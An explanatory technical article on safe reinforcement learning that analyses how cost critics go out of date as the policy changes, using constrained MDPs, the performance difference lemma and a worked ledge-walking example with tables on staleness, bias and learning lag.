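# Out-of-date danger estimates in safe reinforcement learning: cost critics and the changing policy

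## What a cost critic estimates, and for which policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it learns to choose actions that increase its total reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where a high total reward is not enough. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that damages itself, the plant around it or the people working nearby while learning to assemble a new product.

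Many safe reinforcement learning methods train a second network alongside the policy, called a cost critic, to estimate how much harm will follow from a given state or action. That harm depends on how the agent acts afterwards, just as a mountain road is more dangerous for a reckless driver than for a careful one. Training keeps changing how the agent acts, so the critic's estimate can go out of date, and the agent may be judged safe based on behavior it has already abandoned.

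### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Papers in the field trace it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, now with Routledge, which dealt with a single controller that has several objectives at once, such as short delays and high throughput. The ingredients are:

- states $s$, actions $a$, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next;
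- a reward $r(s,a)$ and, kept apart from it, a cost $c(s,a)$, the number the environment gives for harm at that step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards and costs count for less;
- a cost limit $d$.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The cost is often just 1 for a step on which the agent violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise, as in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023).

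A cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a fall 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a fall now. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode (one run of the task) continues for another step. Under this interpretation, later harm counts for less because the episode may end first.

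The problem is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those whose expected cumulative cost is at most $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs that $\pi$ could produce, and $d$ is the budget, which the designer picks. For example, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) used a budget of 25 for every comparison method except one, which has a budget of zero by design.

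Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if harm is simply subtracted from the reward, an agent with a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to earn more than 100 elsewhere. With a separate limit, the designer can state how much harm is acceptable without first guessing how much reward should offset a given amount of harm. Rao and colleagues object that the limit applies only to an average, so a policy that is harmless in most runs and disastrous in a few can satisfy it.

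### Cost values and the Bellman equation

Expected cumulative cost is a single number for a whole policy. Learning algorithms need something finer, which tells one state or action from another. These are the cost values:

$$V_C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q_C^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big].$$

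$V_C^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of future costs if the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum if the agent first takes action $a$, which may be one that $\pi$ would never choose, and then follows $\pi$. The superscript is the policy that the value applies to. Achiam and colleagues called these "on-policy" value functions in 2017, and *CSPO* (2026) defines them the same way.

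The cost value of one step depends on the cost value of the next, and the Bellman equation writes this down:

$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[\,Q_C^\pi(s',a')\,\big], \qquad V_C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,Q_C^\pi(s,a)\,\big].$$

On the right-hand side of the first equation, the environment determines the immediate cost $c(s,a)$ and the next state $s'$ once $s$ and $a$ are fixed. The policy directly determines only the next action $a'$, but $Q_C^\pi(s',a')$ depends in turn on every action the policy chooses after that, until the end of the run. For any given policy the equation has exactly one solution, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains for the identical equation with rewards. An algorithm can reach that solution from any starting guess by applying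 the equation repeatedly. If the policy changes, the solution generally changes too.

A cost critic's estimate depends on how $a'$ is chosen. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes a critic whose equation uses $\min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$ instead of the policy's own choice of $a'$, so the solution does not depend on the policy. It is the cost incurred if every later action is chosen to minimize cost, which may be far below what the agent in training will actually incur.

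A cost critic is a learned approximation $\hat{Q}_C$ of the cost value. For each recorded step, the algorithm uses the critic's own output at the next step to compute the target $c + \gamma \hat{Q}_C(s',a')$, then moves $\hat{Q}_C(s,a)$ towards it. This update does not by itself keep the estimates within the range of possible values. In one run reported in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, a critic without a lower bound of zero drifted to about −800, although the possible values lay between 0 and 100.

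### A model of one step is a different thing

It is easy to confuse a cost critic with a model that predicts only the immediate cost $c(s,a)$. Such a model has no $a'$ in it and so no policy. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained one to predict how a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, changes over a single step. Their data came from 1,000 episodes of purely random actions per task, all collected before the agent began to learn the task. They also tried to keep training the model while the agent learned, and found no benefit. That fits with a target that stays put. (A new policy may still visit states that random actions never reached, so a one-step model can have gaps.)

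A one-step model can miss dangers that take longer to develop. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to physical systems where one or a few corrective actions are enough to avert a violation. A car heading for a wall at full speed has an immediate cost of zero until it hits the wall, and by the time a one-step model predicts the collision, it may be too late to brake. Cost critics are meant for cases like this. They estimate long-term cost, which depends on the policy that chooses the later actions.

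### What algorithms do with the estimate

A cost critic has three main uses.

- It can set a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on cost in the policy's objective. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when estimated cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it when it does not; Bista describes it as a learned price of violation. In Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, the standard form of the method uses the critic's output twice, once to train the policy and once to adjust $\lambda$.
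- It can limit a policy update. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues uses the cost values of the present policy to predict the cost of a slightly different one, and looks for an update whose predicted cost stays within $d$.
- It can filter actions. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, let the agent choose only among actions whose estimated probability of later failure was below a threshold. They call their estimator a safety critic.

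In each case the algorithm compares the estimate with a fixed number, $d$, so a cost critic has to be more accurate than a reward critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A reward estimate can be far off and still useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate that is even slightly on the wrong side of $d$ pushes the multiplier in the wrong direction, even if it ranks the actions correctly.

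Some methods avoid part of this risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) adjusts $\lambda$ using the cost the agent actually incurred in each training episode. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023) uses the average cost over the most recent part of training. The critic then no longer sets the weight on cost, but the policy still learns from it which actions are costly.

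### Old data and the current policy

A critic learns from recorded experience, which may predate the current policy. On-policy data come from the current policy. Off-policy methods also learn from data that other policies produced, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this saves a good deal of interaction with the environment. These methods store transitions $(s, a, r, c, s')$ in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so one transition can be used many times.

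These replay buffers are large. In *RBGA* (2026), a method for dexterous robot manipulation, the buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions, and learning starts only once it contains 500,000. In the set-up of *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), a buffer of a million transitions holds data from policies up to 250,000 gradient updates old.

The Bellman equation shows why a critic trained on such data can still describe the current policy. An old transition records the cost and next state that followed $s$ and $a$, and neither depends on why the agent took that action. Only the next action, $a'$, depends on the policy, and the algorithm can draw it afresh from the current one. Markowitz and colleagues give this as the typical procedure.

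If the algorithm also takes $a'$ from the record, the critic learns about the mixture of all the policies that filled the buffer. Srinivasan and colleagues worry about this mixture when they ask which policy they should train their safety critic for. A reckless early policy in the data can make a cautious action look dangerous, because reckless actions follow it in the record. They therefore collect fresh runs from the latest policy, with the filter switched on, and train the safety critic on those.

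So using a fresh $a'$ trains the critic to estimate costs under the current policy, but the policy may change before those estimates become accurate. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses separate critics for the reward and each cost, so that a change in the multipliers does not abruptly change what any critic has to learn. Each critic still has to model "the agent's changing behavior".

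### The ledge

An example with a single state is small enough to work out by hand. An agent walks along a ledge. At each step it goes fast with probability $p$ and slow otherwise. The chance of falling is 0.02 on a fast step and zero on a slow step. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Since there is only one state, $p$ fully specifies the policy.

Write $V$ for the cost value of standing on the ledge. On the next step the walker falls with probability $0.02p$, at a cost of 1. With probability $1 - 0.02p$ the walker is still on the ledge and faces $V$ again, one step later:

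$$V = 0.02p + 0.99\,(1 - 0.02p)\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{0.02p}{1 - 0.99\,(1 - 0.02p)}.$$

The Bellman equation gives the values for taking a single slow or fast step and then returning to the walker's usual habits: $Q(\text{slow}) = 0.99V$ and $Q(\text{fast}) = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.99V$.

| Probability of going fast, $p$ | Average steps until a fall | $V$ | $Q(\text{slow})$ | $Q(\text{fast})$ |
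|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.671 | 0.664 | 0.671 |

If we read the discount as a 1% chance after each step that the walk ends, $V$ is the probability that the walker falls before the walk ends. This differs from the probability of ever falling on an endless ledge, which is 1 for any walker who sometimes goes fast.

A slow step is perfectly safe, so a model of immediate cost would put it at zero for all three walkers. But the values in the slow-step column rise fourfold, from 0.165 to 0.664, because $Q$ also includes the cost of everything the walker does afterwards. If $Q$ used the minimum over next actions instead of the walker's habits, a slow step would have the value 0 and a fast one 0.02 for every walker.

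The rock is equally slippery and a fast step equally risky in every row of the table; only the walker's behavior differs. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) make the same point about a related quantity, the worst constraint violation on the future trajectory instead of the sum of costs. For a policy that is still learning, they write, "The safety value of a given state s varies when the policy π changes." They also define a version of this quantity that assumes the safest possible policy and so stays fixed during training.

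## How large the error is when the policy has changed

Suppose a critic has learned the cost value of one policy perfectly, and training then replaces that policy with another. As an estimate for the new policy, the critic's output is now wrong by exactly the difference between the two cost values. This difference is the staleness:

$$\text{staleness}(s) = V_C^{\text{new}}(s) - V_C^{\text{old}}(s).$$

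The old policy is the one whose costs the critic estimates, and the new policy is the current one. The definition for a state-action pair is the same, with $Q_C$ in place of $V_C$. In the ledge example, suppose the critic's estimates are for a walker who goes fast on one step in ten, but the walker now goes fast on half of all steps. The critic estimates the chance of a fall before the walk ends at about one in six, but the chance is now about one in two, so the staleness is 0.503 − 0.167 = 0.336.

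*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the value function as a map from policies to values and studies how the values change as the policy varies continuously. In those terms, a critic's staleness is how far the current values are from those the critic last matched. If $p$ drifts from 0.1 to 0.5 and back again, the original critic has no staleness, even though it is old.

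Some papers use "staleness" to mean age. *BRACE* (2026), a method for asynchronous reinforcement learning, counts it in versions. On a set of mathematics problems, the average distance between the critic's prediction and its training target grew from 0.114 at a gap of 5 versions to 0.219 at 15, then stayed between 0.180 and 0.232 up to a gap of 50. The plateau occurs because the method caps the weights through which the version gap can affect the training targets, so it is not evidence that the values of the old and new policies stopped moving apart.

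### Staleness, fitting error and minimisation bias

Real critics are also wrong about the old policy. Let $e(s,a) = Q_C^{\text{old}}(s,a) - \hat{Q}_C(s,a)$ be the amount by which the critic underestimates the old policy's cost. Suppose the algorithm estimates the new policy's cost in state $s$ by averaging the critic's output over the new policy's actions. The estimate then falls short of the truth by

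$$V_C^{\text{new}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{new}}\big[\hat{Q}_C(s,a)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{new}}\big[Q_C^{\text{new}} - Q_C^{\text{old}}\big]}_{\text{staleness}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{old}}\big[e\big]}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{new}}\big[e\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{old}}\big[e\big]}_{\text{minimisation bias}}.$$

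The right-hand side only adds and subtracts the same quantities, so the equation holds for any critic and any two policies. The last term is how much more the critic underestimates the cost of the new policy's actions than that of the old policy's. It is positive if the policy has moved towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, which tends to happen when the policy is trained to lower the critic's output.

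Wu and colleagues explain that this happens even if the critic's errors average out to zero. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.5, and the critic independently estimates each at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is 0.4, so the lower estimate averages 0.45, which is below the true cost of either action. Overestimates do less damage. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a policy tends to avoid actions with large cost estimates, which limits how far an overestimate can spread. An underestimate does spread, because the critic's output at one step is part of the training target for the step before. At that point it has become fitting error, so the split describes a single moment in training.

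Suppose the critic for the careful walker is right about a slow step (0.165) but estimates a fast step at 0.162 instead of 0.182. The walker now goes fast half the time, so the critic's average estimate is 0.164, while the true cost value is 0.503. Of the 0.339 shortfall, 0.329 comes from staleness, 0.008 from minimisation bias and 0.002 from fitting error. The staleness is slightly below the earlier 0.336 because this estimate already uses the new policy's choice of first action and is out of date only from the second action on. Perfect training on the old policy would have removed only 0.010 of the error.

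Convergence proofs for ordinary reinforcement learning separate the error in a similar way. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) studies PPO, a widely used training algorithm. Its main theorem assumes that the critic can represent the current policy's value exactly. Even then, a "tracking lag" remains, along with errors from sampling and clipping. Without that assumption, the critic's squared error is at most twice the lag term plus twice the squared approximation error.

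The proof in *Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (2026) uses an imaginary critic that is identical to the real one up to some earlier update, then keeps learning about the policy frozen at that update. The tracking error is the remaining gap between this critic's estimates and the frozen policy's true values. A second term accounts for how far the policy has drifted since the freeze.

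### Staleness and unfamiliar states

A stale estimate is accurate for an earlier policy, not the current one. In states that the critic's data never covered, the estimate may be wrong for every policy.

Staleness and missing data can produce the same error. Suppose that part of the ledge is wet, that a fast step there leads to a fall 10% of the time instead of 2%, and that the critic has data only from dry rock. The careful walker on wet rock then has a cost value of 0.503, the same as the bold walker on dry rock. The critic's estimate is 0.167 for both, so the error is 0.336 for both. The bold walker's error is all staleness, but the careful walker's policy has not changed, so that error arises because the critic has no data from wet rock.

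Running the old policy many times from the state in question can distinguish a stale critic from one with a fitting error. If the old policy's average cost matches the estimate and the new policy's does not, the critic is stale. If the old policy's average cost does not match either, the critic has a fitting error at that state. More data from the old policy on wet rock would correct the fitting error, but it would not fix staleness, because the critic would still be estimating the careful walker's cost instead of the bold walker's.

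In practice the two problems often arrive together, because a policy that acts differently also ends up in different places. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use a lemma that limits how different those places can be. Write $d^\pi$ for the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in each state. Then

$$\|d^{\text{new}} - d^{\text{old}}\|_1 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\text{old}}}\big[\|\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\|_1\big],$$

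where the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences, which is at most 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99. If the policy moves a little over one percentage point of probability from one action to another in every state, the right-hand side already exceeds 2, and the bound no longer rules out that the new policy visits entirely different states. This is a worst case, and most small changes of policy will move the agent much less than that. But it does mean that a small change in action probabilities is no guarantee of familiar territory.

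### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula gives the staleness using only the old policy's cost values and the states that the new policy visits. This is useful because staleness is defined using the new policy's cost value, which the critic has not learned yet.

The formula is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved for rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard (1960), and Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues note in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* that the lemma was implicit in several earlier analyses. The lemma also holds for costs, unchanged.

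The lemma needs one new quantity, the cost advantage:

$$A_C^{\text{old}}(s,a) = Q_C^{\text{old}}(s,a) - V_C^{\text{old}}(s).$$

The cost advantage compares taking action $a$ once and then following the old policy with following the old policy from the start. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a positive cost advantage means that the action is more costly than expected in that state, and a negative one means that it is safer than expected. The advantage averages to zero over the old policy's actions in every state, because $V_C^{\text{old}}$ is by definition the average of $Q_C^{\text{old}}$ over those actions.

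The lemma states that

$$V_C^{\text{new}}(s) - V_C^{\text{old}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_C^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The old policy's cost advantage gives a score to each action the new policy takes. The staleness is the expected discounted sum of these scores.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Along any run that starts in $s$, consider the sum of $\gamma^t\big[\gamma V_C^{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V_C^{\text{old}}(s_t)\big]$ over all $t$. Each term cancels part of the next one, and since costs are bounded the far end shrinks to zero. Only $-V_C^{\text{old}}(s)$ is left.
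2. The new policy's cost value is the expected sum of $\gamma^t c_t$ over its runs. Subtracting $V_C^{\text{old}}(s)$ is the same as adding the sum from step 1, so the staleness equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c_t + \gamma V_C^{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V_C^{\text{old}}(s_t)\big)\big]$.
3. For a given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the expected value of $c_t + \gamma V_C^{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})$ is $Q_C^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)$, by the Bellman equation. The inner bracket therefore averages to $A_C^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)$.

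A walker could adopt the new policy gradually, first following it for one step before switching to the old one, then for two steps, and so on. Each extra step under the new policy changes the expected cost by the discounted advantage at that step, and in the limit of infinitely many steps he follows the new policy entirely.

The formula implies that the estimate for a state can be stale even if the policy has not changed there, as long as it has changed in states the agent reaches later. The walker who approaches the ledge exactly as before still faces a higher cost if he has become bolder on the ledge itself. A policy can also change a great deal without making the estimate stale, if the changes are in states the agent no longer reaches or if extra care in some states offsets extra risk in others.

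The same proof works if any bounded function $f(s)$ takes the place of $V_C^{\text{old}}$. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, state the lemma in this form (their own use of it is to compare a policy with a fixed backup policy), and *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) gives a full proof. If $f$ is the critic's own estimate $\hat{V}_C$, the formula becomes

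$$V_C^{\text{new}}(s) - \hat{V}_C(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c_t + \gamma \hat{V}_C(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_C(s_t)\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

This is the critic's total error from all causes. The bracketed term is the gap between the critic's estimate at one step and its training target. Even if that gap is zero on the old policy's behavior, it can be large on the new policy's.

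### Checking the formula on the ledge

For the careful walker ($p = 0.1$), the cost advantage of a slow step is −0.00167 and that of a fast step is 0.01503. The careful walker takes nine slow steps for every fast one, so these average to zero, as they should. The new walker takes slow and fast steps equally often, so the average becomes 0.00668 per step.

The error also depends on how long the new walker stays on the ledge. At $p = 0.5$ he survives each step with probability 0.99, and the discount factor is also 0.99, so each step counts 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 times as much as the one before. The expected discounted number of steps is therefore $1/(1 - 0.9801) = 50.25$. Multiplying this by 0.00668 gives 0.336, which equals 0.503 − 0.167.

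The calculation has to use the states that the new policy visits. The careful walker, who follows the old policy, stays on the ledge longer, for 83.5 discounted steps, because he falls less often. Using his 83.5 steps with the same advantages gives 0.557, which is two-thirds too high. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch". Advantages that are small on average over the states one policy visits can be large over the states another visits. On the ledge, the mismatch exaggerates the staleness. In a task where the bolder policy reaches dangerous places that the old one never visited, the mismatch would hide some of the staleness.

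*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives the lemma the other way round, so it can be applied with the old policy's states and the new policy's cost values. In the ledge example, this again gives 83.5 × 0.00402 = 0.336. An exact answer therefore requires either the new policy's states or its cost values, and an algorithm with only old data and an old critic has neither.

The approximation with old states is much more accurate for small policy changes. If $p$ goes from 0.10 to 0.15, the approximation gives a staleness of 0.070, and the true value is 0.064. Achiam and colleagues rely on this accuracy when they predict the cost of a slightly different policy, and their trust-region bound limits the error.

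### Small changes over a long horizon

The average advantage is only 0.00668, or less than one additional fall in a hundred steps, but staleness is large because this amount adds up over every step the walker spends on the ledge. Kakade and Langford express this by writing the difference between two policies as an average advantage multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. On the ledge the effective multiplier is about half that, because a fall ends the episode and no advantage accumulates afterwards.

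The table shows the change from $p = 0.1$ to $p = 0.5$ for three discount factors.

| Discount factor | Mean advantage per step | Expected discounted steps | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00786 | 9.2 | 0.072 |
| 0.99 | 0.00668 | 50.3 | 0.336 |
| 0.999 | 0.00267 | 91.0 | 0.243 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the staleness almost five times as large. Raising it further to 0.999 makes the staleness smaller, because the harm can happen only once. At 0.999, even the careful walker falls before the walk ends two times out of three, which leaves less room for the probability of a fall to increase. If the walker could get up and continue, and incurred a cost of 1 for each fall, the staleness would be 0.08, 0.8 and 8 for the three discount factors, in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

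Staleness also depends on where the policy starts. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) considers a critic that still describes the previous policy, and bounds the resulting error by a constant times the distance the policy's parameters have moved. Small enough steps are therefore guaranteed to cause little staleness, but the constant has to cover the worst case. With the original discount factor of 0.99, one percentage point more of fast steps adds about 0.020 to the cost value of a walker who never goes fast, but about 0.002 for a walker who almost always does. At least in this example, the estimates for the safest policies go out of date fastest, because the careful walker spends longer on the ledge, so a change in habits applies to more steps, and he also has more to lose from a fall.

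### Estimates that are too low and estimates that are too high

The staleness has the same sign as the sum of advantages. If the new policy favors actions with a higher cost than the old policy's average, the old estimate is too low. The agent appears safer than it is, and an algorithm that relies on the critic will let it violate the limit. If the new policy favors lower-cost actions, the old estimate is too high, and the algorithm will keep penalizing a policy that is already safe enough, which reduces its reward.

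On the ledge, the two errors are equal in size and opposite in sign. When a walker slows from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.1$, the old critic's estimate is 0.503 and the true cost value is 0.167. The lemma gives the same difference, since an average advantage of −0.00402 over 83.5 steps comes to −0.336.

A Lagrange multiplier that is slow to adjust causes a similar pair of problems even if the critic is accurate. *CSPO* describes unsafe behavior while the multiplier is still too small, followed by excessive caution once it has grown too large. If costs swing above and below the limit, the cause may therefore be a stale critic, a slow multiplier, or both.

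The critic's estimates can be too low in some states and too high in others. For example, a delivery robot may have learned to brake earlier at crossings but cut corners in corridors. The old estimates could still be nearly right when averaged over whole runs. A multiplier that depends only on that average would be unaffected, but a safety filter that checks individual actions would be too strict at crossings and too lenient in corridors.

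### Why a fixed limit makes small errors matter

Suppose the limit on the walker's cost value is 0.20. At $p = 0.10$ his cost value is 0.167, which is within the limit. If he then goes fast on 15% of his steps instead of 10%, his true cost value rises to 0.231, which is over the limit, but the old critic's estimate is still 0.167. An increase of about two and a half percentage points, to $p = 0.125$, is enough to reach the limit.

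The old critic's estimate puts the walker 0.033 under the limit, so the algorithm lowers the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight on cost. The walker is actually 0.031 over the limit, so the algorithm should raise the multiplier by nearly the same amount. Wu and colleagues note that in the underlying optimization problem, the ideal multiplier is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds the limit and zero otherwise. Real algorithms change the multiplier gradually, so it doesn't jump between these extremes, but it still moves in the wrong direction.

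This happens even though the old critic still ranks the walker's actions correctly. A fast step has a higher cost than a slow one for every value of $p$, and the difference is similar (0.017 at $p = 0.10$ and 0.015 at $p = 0.15$).

An out-of-date critic can also rank options in the wrong order. Suppose the walker can choose between the ledge and a detour with a cost value of 0.30. The ledge is safer than the detour for the careful walker, at 0.167, but more dangerous for the walker who goes fast half the time, at 0.503. A critic whose estimates still describe the careful walker would wrongly rate the ledge as safer for the faster one. Reward critics can make this kind of mistake as well.

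An out-of-date critic can also make a safety filter with a fixed limit allow actions it should block. Suppose the filter blocks any action with an estimated cost above 0.20. The old critic estimates 0.165 for a slow step on the ledge and 0.182 for a fast one, so the filter allows both of the walker's actions there. For the walker at $p = 0.15$, the true costs are 0.229 and 0.244, so the filter would have blocked both with an accurate critic.

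## Why the critic trails a moving policy

A critic keeps learning while the policy changes, and each update moves its estimates towards the current policy's cost values. How far the estimates lag depends on how fast the critic learns compared with how fast those values change.

In the simplest model, the true cost value $V_k$ rises by $D$ with every update, and the critic closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap:

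$$\hat{V}_{k+1} = \hat{V}_k + \alpha\,(V_k - \hat{V}_k), \qquad V_{k+1} = V_k + D.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the error $e_k = V_k - \hat{V}_k$:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,e_k + D.$$

The error stops growing once each update removes as much of it, $\alpha e$, as the policy's change adds, $D$. The critic therefore lags by a steady error of $D/\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D = 0.002$, the walker adds about 0.16 percentage points of fast steps per update near the limit of 0.20 on the ledge. The critic's estimate settles 0.04 below the true cost value. The true value takes 20 updates to rise by 0.04, so the settled estimate equals the true value from 20 updates earlier and crosses any limit 20 updates late. When the estimate reaches 0.20, the true value is 0.24.

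If the policy changes three times as fast, the error triples to 0.12, and the true value is 0.32 when the estimate reaches 0.20. The delay is still 20 updates, because it equals $1/\alpha$ however fast the policy changes. If the walker is slowing down instead, the estimate is too high by the same amounts.

A larger $\alpha$ would reduce the lag but make the estimate noisier. Near the limit, the discounted cost of a single walk has a standard deviation of about 0.27. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this leaves a random error of about 0.04 in the estimate, as large as the lag. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the lag drops to 0.01, but the random error rises to about 0.09. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest at an $\alpha$ of about 0.06. This best value grows as $D^{2/3}$, so the critic should learn faster when the policy changes faster, but the lag still increases.

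### Bootstrapping

The simple model assumes that every update uses the full observed cost of a walk under the current policy. Most cost critics bootstrap instead, which means that they learn from their own estimate at the next step. On the ledge, the average training target is then $0.02p + 0.99(1-0.02p)\hat{V}$. By the Bellman equation, the gap between this target and the present estimate is

$$\big[1 - 0.99\,(1-0.02p)\big]\,(V - \hat{V}).$$

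Each update closes a fraction $\alpha$ of this smaller gap, so the critic's error shrinks at a rate of $\alpha$ times the term in square brackets. Where the cost value is 0.20 ($p \approx 0.125$), that term is about 0.0125. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the critic then needs about 1,600 updates to remove about 63% of an error (one time constant), compared with 20 updates when it learns from full observed returns.

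The bootstrapping critic learns slowly because the walker falls on only about one step in 400. On every other step, the target is 0.99 times the critic's own estimate, which adds almost no new information. To keep the lag at 0.04, the policy would have to change 80 times more slowly than in the first example. If the walker suddenly switches from $p = 0.1$ to $p = 0.5$, the estimate of a critic that learns from full returns crosses the limit of 0.20 on the third update, while a bootstrapping critic's estimate takes about 100 updates.

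On the ledge, the critic learns most slowly when the policy is safe. Its time constant is about 670 updates for a walker who always goes fast and 2,000 for one who never does. The true value also changes fastest for the most careful walkers, so their estimates go out of date soonest.

Bootstrapping does not waste experience, though. If each step carries a 1% chance that the walk ends, a walk near the limit lasts about 80 steps, and 20 complete walks take about 1,600 steps. A bootstrapping critic that makes one update per step needs the same amount of experience. It can also go over stored steps many times without sending the walker out again. What it needs is a large number of updates before the policy moves on. (Updating the policy less often than the critic, a common remedy, provides them.)

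Multi-step returns fall between the two extremes. They add up the observed costs of $n$ steps before using the critic's estimate, so the bracket becomes $1 - [0.99(1-0.02p)]^n$. Many algorithms average over all values of $n$, with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to long returns as it approaches 1 (this $\lambda$ is not the Lagrange multiplier). The table gives the results near the limit with $\alpha = 0.05$. Its last row adds a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic.

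| Training target | Closing rate | Time constant in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full observed return | $\alpha$ | 20 |
| Average over $n$ with $\lambda = 0.95$ | $0.20\alpha$ | 99 |
| 10-step return | $0.12\alpha$ | 170 |
| One step, bootstrapped | $0.0125\alpha$ | 1,600 |
| One step, with a target network | $0.0011\alpha$ | 17,600 |

Longer returns help only if the data are recent. The observed costs come from the policy that took the steps, so a long return from old data quickly moves the critic toward the cost value of an old policy. A one-step target with a next action sampled from the current policy moves the critic slowly, but toward the current policy's value.

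### Target networks and replay buffers

Many algorithms compute the bootstrapped target from a target network, a copy of the critic that moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the critic after each update. This steadies learning, because the target no longer jumps whenever the critic does, but it adds a second delay. On the ledge the time constant is about $80 \times (1/\alpha + 1/\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.005$, this is $80 \times (20 + 200)$, or 17,600 updates.

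Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, tested target networks on simulated robots that learn only from the most recent step. They varied $\tau$ from 0, where the copy never changes, to 1, which is equivalent to having no copy. Target networks brought no benefit, and only large values of $\tau$ performed about as well as having no target network. The result may not apply to methods with large replay buffers because, as Vasan and colleagues note, the delay can help keep the target stable in those methods. Their method needed three kinds of normalization and scaling to learn without a copy, and it was less sample-efficient than methods that learn from batches of stored data.

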